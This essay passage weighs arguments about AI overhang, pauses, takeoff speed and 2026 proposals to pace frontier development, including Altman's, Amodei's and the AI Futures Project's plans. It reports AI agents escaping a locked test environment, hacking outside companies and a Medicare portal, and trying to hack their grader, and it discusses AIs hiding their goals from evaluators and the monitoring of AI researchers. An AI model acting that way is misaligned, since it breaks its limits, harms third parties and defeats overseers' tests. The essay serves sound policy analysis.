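The 2028 breakthrough leaves more unused hardware than the 2034 one, but a much smaller efficiency gap. In this example, Altman's claim that an early AGI means less overhang therefore holds for the efficiency gap but not for the hardware. The gap would also be small if AGI came late because chips were scarce, since developers would have had to find very efficient algorithms first.

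Altman's claim is easiest to defend when the alternative to early arrival is a halt.

### A two-year pause

Suppose a developer's largest training run uses one unit of compute today, and the compute it could use grows fourfold a year. Suppose also that all developers now stop training larger models for two years.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run without a pause | 1 | 4 | 16 |
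| Largest run with a two-year pause | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The pause replaces two fourfold increases in compute with one sixteenfold increase, so nobody gets to study or adapt to the intermediate model. But a sixteenfold increase in compute does not make a model 16 times as capable. If each quadrupling adds about the same amount of capability, the jump in capability is about as large as two ordinary steps.

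The example assumes that chip investment continues as before. *Against argument from overhang risk*, another LessWrong post, disputes this, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for chips, so companies would spend less on designing and making them, and fewer people would enter the field. If usable compute only doubled each year during the pause, the jump at the end would be fourfold, no bigger than an ordinary annual increase.

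Critics replied that companies would still want chips to run existing models, and that manufacturers would take years to change their plans. This reply is stronger now that AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models they have already trained. A short pause on training alone would probably leave most chip demand intact. An open-ended pause, or one that also restricted the use of AI, could discourage investors from funding new data centres.

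The example also leaves out better algorithms. If researchers keep tripling algorithmic efficiency each year, effective compute rises 144-fold at the end of the pause, which is still equal to two years of ordinary twelvefold growth. One critic of the LessWrong post calculated a far larger jump of about 32,000-fold for a three-year pause by multiplying a 64-fold gain from chips, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending.

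That total is probably much too high. It assumes three new generations of graphics chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, but the two generations behind the fourfold figure came out about two years apart. At that pace, chips would improve eightfold in three years. Most of the total also reflects growth that would happen without a pause, since fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency multiply to about 3,400 over three years.

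Finally, the developer might not use all the compute at once. During a pause on training, the new chips would mostly serve customers, and moving them all to training would cut off the developer's revenue. Developers also learn from each run how to do the next. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a very large run would go better if the developer had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. It predicts an outcome somewhere between a full catch-up and a return to the old rate of progress. If the developer quadrupled its compute when the pause ended and again six months later, people would have half a year with the intermediate model instead of a full year.

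Even partial catch-up would make progress faster for a while, but in economists' models this isn't necessarily more dangerous, contrary to the usual assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. With compute growing fourfold a year, a lab would resume at twice its former speed after a one-year pause and four times after a two-year pause. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the lab waits while its models are still fairly safe and then spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about 13 months raises the risk, because the lab waits with a dangerous model in use.

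Gan's result assumes that the danger of each advance depends on how far capabilities move, not how quickly, which people worried about overhang would reject. Gan acknowledges that the catch-up could add risk if doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly danger of advancing. This could happen if testers were unable to keep up. The probabilities come from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

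### Overhangs in other technologies

Technologies that stopped progressing for outside reasons and later resumed could show whether catch-up growth is common. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) found no good example in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. In a good example, an outside event would interrupt steady progress while the technology's main input kept improving, and progress would then quickly return to the old trend.

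The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and once private buyers could get these engines, jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly within two years. But the record never quite caught up with its earlier trend, and it soon stalled again. Few people invested much in fast cars, so the case is weak evidence about a technology as valuable as AI.

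Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, with a pause followed by rapid catch-up. But the pause was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology and then allows it again.

Prohibition in the United States is closer to that situation. Between 1920 and 1933, alcohol production continued abroad and American industry improved, so American producers could have returned with much cheaper methods. AI Impacts could not find suitable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

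A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the search proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars, as an example. One dataset shows US naval tonnage rising from about 2 million in 1940 to 11 million in 1945. The researcher who ran the search checked the data and found it badly unreliable, with some figures apparently wrong by a factor of ten. Another participant argued that a war with Japan would have led to a huge American shipbuilding programme with or without the treaty.

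AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that seems to have no future, and makers of its inputs lose a customer.

The search is a good reason not to assume that progress will catch up after a delay, but it is weak evidence about AI. In very few of the hundreds of graphs had an outside constraint stopped progress on a technology and then been fully removed, so an overhang had few chances to appear. A reader of the AI Impacts blog added that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself. AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

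### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

Anyone who counts on scarce chips to slow takeoff has a reason not to make chips abundant.

In early 2024, Altman appeared to be trying to do that. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) reported that he was seeking billions of dollars for a worldwide network of chip factories. People familiar with his thinking said he feared a chip shortage towards the end of the decade. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted up to $7 trillion. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) put that at about 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

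The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had worried about a year earlier. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. Zvi Mowshowitz went further, in a reaction quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Lovely's article: "The entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move." Altman's public answer to his critics did not mention overhang; he said they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why the effort would fail.

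A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the article defended Altman, arguing that chips are most dangerous when they pile up unused and a new kind of AI suddenly takes them over. The participant expected new factories to take about five years to start producing, and developers to use each batch of chips immediately and learn from every larger system. On this view, Altman was spreading out an investment that would otherwise come in a rush after AGI.

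This defence works against the fear of a single enormous jump, but it does not show that takeoff would be slower with the extra factories than without them. If AGI needs a fixed amount of compute, faster chip production makes it arrive sooner and then supplies more chips faster afterwards. If AGI still requires better algorithms, more chips will exist when those algorithms are found. Takeoff would probably be faster in both cases.

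Some participants on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that Altman might want special chips to keep OpenAI ahead, perhaps because he thinks AI would be safer with OpenAI in the lead. Others replied that the plan seemed to be about increasing the world's chip supply. Another participant thought Altman might believe that faster AI is good for people alive today. Both are possible motives for building chip factories, but they don't support the claim that OpenAI should hurry because chips are scarce.

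OpenAI has continued to expand its access to compute. In June 2026, it unveiled Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models (Semafor, *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips*, 2026). Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman has also given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres. If Altman still holds his 2023 view of overhang, it does not seem to restrain the company's investment.

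### Software overhang

Using up spare hardware can leave more room for sudden progress in software. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes three reserves that developers draw on: higher spending, more efficient hardware and more efficient software. In its model, takeoff begins when combined progress from the three reaches a fixed level. A developer that reaches that level mainly by spending more has used less of the software reserve, so AI researchers can then improve software quickly.

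In the model, heavy spending also lets a developer run more AI researchers after training ends, because it can run them on the larger training cluster. When spending rises three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum takeoff speed more than doubles, from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Without this effect, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author warns that these numbers are illustrative and that several parameters are arbitrary. A commenter objected that the model underestimates the benefit of using up the spending reserve early, because the reserve should grow over time as the world makes more chips.

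In the model, a pause that mainly stopped research on algorithms could make takeoff faster, because it would leave more improvements for AI to find. Racing to AGI by building ever larger clusters could also make takeoff faster, so the result is awkward for both sides of the debate. Of the ways to reach AGI early, only faster software progress clearly shrinks the overhang, and it also makes AGI cheaper for everyone else to build.

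### What present shortages imply

Developers cannot currently expand their computing power suddenly. According to the investor Tunguz in *The AI Cost Stack*, manufacturers have sold out of gas turbines through 2029, and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid take nearly three years to arrive. The International Energy Agency also lists shortages of chip packaging and memory, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

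These shortages support part of Altman's case. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress at different ratios of available computing capacity to the capacity that AGI needs. With eight times as much as AGI needs, hardware never slows progress to superintelligence. With twice as much, capacity runs short between AGI and superintelligence and lengthens the transition. With three quarters as much, hardware delays AGI itself. If the ratio would be two without a pause, a one-year pause in which capacity grew fourfold would raise it to eight, and hardware would no longer slow the transition.

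An overhang can exist despite today's hardware shortage, because developers could move chips from serving customers to training. A pause in 2027 could also add to the overhang, because suppliers have full order books and would keep delivering equipment for some time after the pause began, unless buyers cancelled.

### When overhang is a reason not to slow down

A slowdown has to meet several conditions before overhang makes it counterproductive:

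- **Usable compute keeps growing.** This is likely under a short limit on training runs. It is less likely if governments also restrict chip production, an option that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises because cheap hardware would let more and smaller groups build superintelligence.
- **The limit ends suddenly, or someone evades it.** A court might strike it down, or a rival's breakthrough might frighten a government into lifting it. A gradually rising limit leaves less to release. If permitted compute doubled each year while usable compute quadrupled, the jump after two years would be fourfold instead of sixteenfold.
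- **Developers can quickly turn the extra compute into capability.** If they need to train intermediate models first, much of the lost time with those models comes back.
- **The time lost later is worth more than the time gained.** A pause that adds two years now and removes one year near AGI does harm only if the later year is more than twice as useful for safety.

Evasion becomes a bigger problem the longer a pause lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. If the trailing country secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed two years later, growth in computing power would cut that to less than six months, leaving inspectors much less time to detect the violation. In Gan's example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or about 32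 months if it costs half as much.

The value of later time is the hardest condition to judge. Safety researchers may learn much more from models close to AGI than from today's, which favours keeping the final steps slow. But if AGI would otherwise arrive during the pause, the pause also delays the danger. And if takeoff would have lasted only a year or two anyway, the catch-up would shorten it much only if developers used up the overhang within months.

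## The argument that early arrival with slow takeoff is safest

In the best-known claim of his 2023 post, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought "the safest quadrant" of the matrix of date and speed was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". One of his three reasons was overhang. He also expected an early arrival to make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff to give people more time to adapt and to learn from real systems how to make them safe.

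Altman's argument works only if hurrying makes a slow takeoff more likely, and if the extra time during takeoff is worth more than the years lost before it. It also assumes that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, and that people can get through an early slow takeoff at all. He was not claiming that AGI in 2028 would be safer than AGI in 2050 if takeoff were equally slow in both cases; the later date would then be better because it would allow 22 more years of preparation.

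### Why a slow takeoff looks safer

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the basic case in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Before takeoff, safety researchers have to guess what form AGI will take, so a lot of their work may be useless. During a slow takeoff they could study something close to the real system, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and people could do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as they had done before.

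Events in 2026 fit this argument fairly well. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The incident also helped persuade Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the industry should slow down. The agents did little damage, so developers got a warning from systems still too weak to cause a disaster.

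A slow takeoff also gives rivals time to catch up, so more companies and countries would control powerful AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether this is good overall. With several comparable systems, the balance of power would stay closer to what it is now, and a failure in one system would be less likely to determine the overall outcome. But with more developers, it is more likely that at least one would cut corners on safety.

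A more basic objection is that people can learn only from failures they can see. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a capable AI with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Extra years of testing such a system could produce only reassuring results. This makes a slow takeoff less valuable, but it gives little reason to prefer a fast one, which would leave even less time to look for hidden failures.

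### Whether an early arrival makes takeoff slower

Hurrying clearly reduces overhang only when the alternative is a halt, so much of the argument depends on coordination. In 2023 the case for coordinating early was reasonable, because only a handful of companies could train leading models, all of them were Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be extremely dangerous. OpenAI noted that AGI seemed to require huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was working on it. After a delay, there might be more developers, they might be less cautious, and hardware might eventually become cheap enough for some of them to work in secret.

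Much of that has already happened. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's companies all compete, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Many of the Chinese models have open weights, so nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. Axios describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. A lab can gain by racing ahead if its rivals slow down, and it falls behind if they race and it doesn't. So every lab races, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

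This supports the claim that coordination gets harder as the field grows, but it does not show that hurrying helps. New competitors enter because AI has become profitable and easier to copy, and a company that hurries brings about both changes sooner. There could be as many developers if AGI arrives in 2028 after a race as if it arrives in 2035 after slower progress.

Coordination may also get easier as AGI approaches, because the danger is easier to see. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a slowdown is much harder to carry out than to endorse, and competition law may prevent rivals from jointly limiting what they develop. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government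 support for this reason. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own rules for safety talks between companies.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is another problem for the argument. If AGI arrives in 2028 because AI is speeding up research, that same speedup will also make the takeoff faster. A takeoff in 2040 might be faster still, because the same feedback loop could run on far more chips. But an early date does not guarantee a slow takeoff, and Altman never said it did. In the same post, he expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly" even if the transition started slowly.

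### What a year during takeoff is worth

Suppose that without hurrying there would be ten years before AGI and one year of takeoff. Hurrying changes this to five years before and three during. If a takeoff year is worth *v* earlier years, the first schedule is worth 10 + *v* and the second 5 + 3*v*. Hurrying is better when

5 + 3*v* > 10 + *v*, or *v* > 2.5

The break-even value of *v* is the number of earlier years lost divided by the number of takeoff years gained. If losing five earlier years added only six months of takeoff, a takeoff year would have to be worth more than ten earlier ones. Uncertainty about the gain also raises the break-even value. If the same five-year loss had a 50% chance of adding two takeoff years and otherwise added none, *v* would have to exceed 5.

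A takeoff year could be worth that much, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guesses, with far more people doing more useful research, imply a value well above 2.5. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models let researchers learn much more about what can go wrong. Legislators also tend to respond to problems they can already see.

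However, some preparation takes years no matter how urgent it becomes, such as training researchers, drafting laws, and developing ways for governments to check that others are keeping an agreement. If takeoff lasts a year, most of this work has to start beforehand. The takeoff years are also dangerous because powerful systems are already running, so a fair comparison has to weigh that danger against the value of what people learn.

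Even a very high value for *v* is mainly a reason to slow down during takeoff. It is a reason to hurry beforehand only if hurrying makes the later slowdown possible. By late 2026, there was also little time left to give up in exchange for a slower takeoff, since someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 does not have five years to give up before then.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar recommendation for a different reason. He asks what would be best for people who are already alive. In his simplest model they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching at once is better than never launching when

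1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Waiting may be even better if safety work is reducing the risk. With 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, about 2.5% of people die each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5% of its current value, for example from 80% to over 82%.

In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is less than ten years. For many settings, he concludes that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom shares the 2023 preference for an early arrival and a careful final stage, but he wants to hurry because people are dying of disease and old age, and he would slow the final stage with a deliberate pause.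 The model leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer delay. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Whether people can survive this path

The safest of the four combinations could still be too dangerous to accept. Optimists expect developers to slow down if tests reveal a serious danger. They also expect AI to do much of the work of making its successors safe, because checking safety research should be easier than producing it. Language models may be easier to align than the AI researchers once imagined, because they learn a lot about human preferences from human writing.

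The Hugging Face incident is evidence against relying on any of these hopes. OpenAI paused training only after its agents had broken into other companies, so its tests had not prevented the harm. The agents were built on language models, yet they attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei describes them as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

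Experts disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. In *AI 2027*'s successor project, Kokotajlo and his colleagues plan for about a decade. Kokotajlo considers three months absurdly short. He thinks ten years would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but that vast numbers of trustworthy AIs doing it might solve the problem in a few years.

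If Kokotajlo is right, the three-year takeoff in the earlier example would win the comparison with a one-year takeoff and still probably end badly.

### The objection that nobody can choose takeoff speed

Critics of the 2023 passage pointed out that companies cannot pick a quadrant. They can bring AGI forward by spending more, but takeoff speed depends mostly on features of the technology, such as how much AI can improve its own software, so a company that hurries in the hope of a slow takeoff might get a fast one.

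Defenders can reply that hurrying might still be the better bet. The table gives invented chances of a good outcome.

| | If developers hurry | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival slows takeoff | 60% | 40% |
| Takeoff speed is the same either way | 30% | 40% |

Hurrying gains 20 percentage points in the first case but loses 10 in the second, because there is less time to prepare. Hurrying is therefore better if the first case is more than one-third likely to be true.

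The reply is much stronger if the second case is almost hopeless. If the chances in the second row were 1% and 2%, hurrying would be better even if early arrival had only a 5% chance of slowing takeoff. But this assumes that preparation achieves almost nothing when takeoff speed is fixed, which many critics deny. Laws, security and safety research could matter most in a fast takeoff, when nobody has time to start them. The calculation is a fair answer to the claim that hurrying makes no sense unless companies control takeoff speed, but it does not show that hurrying is wise.

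Governments and companies could also try to control takeoff speed directly, for instance by limiting how developers use AI in their own research. If they can do that, they have much less reason to hurry to build transformative AI.

### The July 2026 employee letter

Altman's post included a promise to be more careful later. OpenAI expected developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased training compute. The blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this promise to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

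In 2026 many people inside the industry decided it was time for such plans. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July employee letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories want governments to prepare ways of coordinating later and do not ask anyone to slow down now. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

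The letter continues the part of the 2023 argument about slowing down at critical junctures. It also shows that the hope that an early arrival would make coordination easy was largely unmet. Three years after the 2023 argument, the letter's signatories wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace progress and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's September essay goes further and says that developers must slow down now. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he gives the faster progress since the summer as his reason. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

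- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

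Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into principles for American legislation at the end of November. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block dangerous training or releases. The most specific measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a model with significantly greater capabilities, during which it could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

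The waiting period applies to internal deployment, where the research feedback loop happens. But it slows the loop only a little, because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delay for two milestones, assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay for superintelligence.

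| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other, and Lifland stresses that his estimates are highly uncertain. Still, 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The other principles might add some time, but nobody can estimate how much until legislators decide when the government may block a model.

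Lifland supports most of the principles but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a purely domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the US was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

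Of the current proposals, Amodei's is the closest to the 2023 argument. He also thinks that time with powerful models is far more valuable than time before them, that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. But Altman hoped that an early arrival would help make takeoff slow, while Amodei wants rules that would slow progress even though AGI is coming early.

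### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. Anthropic is an obvious target for accusations of regulatory capture because it is ahead in the race it wants to slow. Karpf notes that it is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should police itself even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's earlier call, in June, for a way to pause development came days after the company confidentially filed for its share sale. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat", protecting the leaders from competition.

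The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Rivals who agree to limit development could also use the agreement to compete less, so private coordination deserves the most suspicion. Large companies can bear the costs of testing and audits more easily than small ones. The waiting period, by contrast, would probably hurt the leader most, because a company that is catching up could keep using its existing models while the leader's newest one went unused.

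Amodei has also rejected two things that a company seeking protection would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying AI legislation should not shield companies from lawsuits. This makes simple regulatory capture a less likely explanation for his position. Karpf's question about who sets the pace remains, and it is a good reason to have governments and independent evaluators decide.

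### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a far more ambitious proposal, a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The agreement does not require the two countries to trust each other. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The paper estimates that they could find about 98.5% of the existing chips. They then move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Companies can keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. Companies must also publish their research methods, which helps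 safety researchers and lets other companies catch up.

In the mid-2030s, both countries pause AI development at top-expert-dominating AI. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, where other AIs and people monitor them. If they fail to solve the problem, the pause can continue indefinitely. The rest of society would hardly notice a slowdown, since the economy would grow by up to 100% a year.

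Kokotajlo takes overhang seriously because, if the agreement collapsed, countries might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they had when the agreement began. Plan A therefore requires them to destroy the data centres built since then if the agreement breaks down. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or build its new data centres in third countries, where the other could destroy them without starting a war.

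The group also has reasons not to go more slowly. Arms control agreements can break down. The START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might eventually build superintelligence in secret, though the group thinks this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI steadily easier to build in small facilities.

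The authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. He considers every alternative worse.

Plan A keeps the 2023 claims that a slow takeoff is safer and that time with near-human systems is especially valuable, but it abandons the idea of early arrival. It also predicts that coordination will become possible late, after a series of alarming advances has convinced governments that they are losing control.

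### The case for stopping

Some critics think any plan to continue AI development is too dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose views Bostrom disputes, argue for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. They would eventually accept superintelligence, but apparently only after a very long delay.

The ban on research matters because algorithms may become much more efficient. In the online discussion of Plan A, one participant objected that the plan's openness would help researchers find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, where inspectors could not detect it. Kokotajlo replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress. He was open to stricter limits with enough political support, but warned that restricting what researchers can publish would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The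 scenario also includes a longer halt, Plan S, which it describes as possibly even better than Plan A.

Of these proposals, a ban departs furthest from the 2023 argument. Altman thought stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, and Amodei still rejects even a pause. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are enormous, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

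Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, when in Häggström's view the only safe choice was to stop. After seeing the 14-day waiting period, he revised the proposed speed to 85.

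Slowing AI development would be enough to keep it safe if evaluators could reliably detect a dangerous system before it did irreversible harm, and if developers then stopped in time. But if capable systems can hide their goals during tests, as Kokotajlo fears, evaluators may not detect the danger until it is too late. In that case, no pace would be slow enough without better ways of looking inside the models.

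## Gradual deployment: what it is supposed to achieve and what can go wrong

Tests are not a developer's only way to find out how a model behaves. It can also release the model and watch what happens. In 2023, OpenAI made four separate claims about what releasing successively stronger systems would achieve:

- Real use reveals faults that tests miss.
- People and governments can adapt while the stakes are still low.
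- Many small steps avoid a single large one that has to go right the first time.
- Wide access spreads the benefits of AI and the power that comes with it.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a developer could learn about faults from a few thousand trusted users without spreading power.

### Faults that tests miss

Testers can check only the situations they think of, and they run far fewer conversations than the public does. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the fault about 90% of the time, but a million real conversations would contain about ten examples. The developer would still have to find those ten among all the others.

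OpenAI has a method for this kind of search. AI models look through past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse, then judge whether something ChatGPT did caused it. Researchers report on OpenAI's alignment blog that such conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The method would be less likely to catch bad advice that pleased the user.

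METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the list cannot show whether real use reveals more than testing does. Of the 24 incidents, 21 come from system cards, the safety reports Anthropic publishes when it launches a model, so most of that real use was probably by Anthropic's own staff and early users before launch. A developer can evidently learn a good deal from real work without a public release.

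Companies can also do a great many internal runs. In 2026, OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Public use adds variety, because a company's engineers seldom use a model as a fraudster or a lonely teenager would.

Lessons from weak models may not apply to much stronger ones. Lessons about users probably transfer best, since fraudsters who trick one model into helping them will try similar tricks on the next. Lessons about a model's own behaviour are less reliable, because a stronger model may detect when people are watching it or cheat in ways its predecessor could not. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects AI's emergent behaviours to become "increasingly difficult to predict", and argues for continuing to deploy and learn in steps because of this. But the same unpredictability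 is a reason to expect the lessons of each step to go out of date sooner.

Small steps between models help because a model usually resembles its immediate predecessor more than one from five years earlier. But if a small improvement made a model able to deceive its testers, the evidence from earlier models could suddenly become unreliable.

### Adapting between releases

OpenAI wanted people to experience AI for themselves and work out what they want from it "while the stakes are relatively low". A teacher who has marked essays written by a chatbot, or a legislator who has used one, may understand the technology better than someone who has only read forecasts.

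So far, the evidence that releases have this effect is mixed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published three years after the launch of ChatGPT, called the gap between AI's abilities and most people's use of it "immense" and said that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. A release makes new abilities available, but many people never try them.

Some of the clearest government responses have followed accidents rather than releases. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal, Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. The agent was internal to OpenAI, so the public had not been using it.

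Companies can change their minds too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for four Californian bills, including some it had not endorsed before, and gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason.

Gradual deployment protects people against sudden change but does not slow the overall pace of change, and society may not be able to adapt between releases that are only months apart. Since the Medicare breach in June 2026, OpenAI has launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while Australia is still preparing its law. If a country needs three years to adapt to each new level of AI and a new level arrives every four months, the country will always be nine levels behind. Making each step half as large and releasing twice as often would not help, because AI would still improve by the same amount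 in three years.

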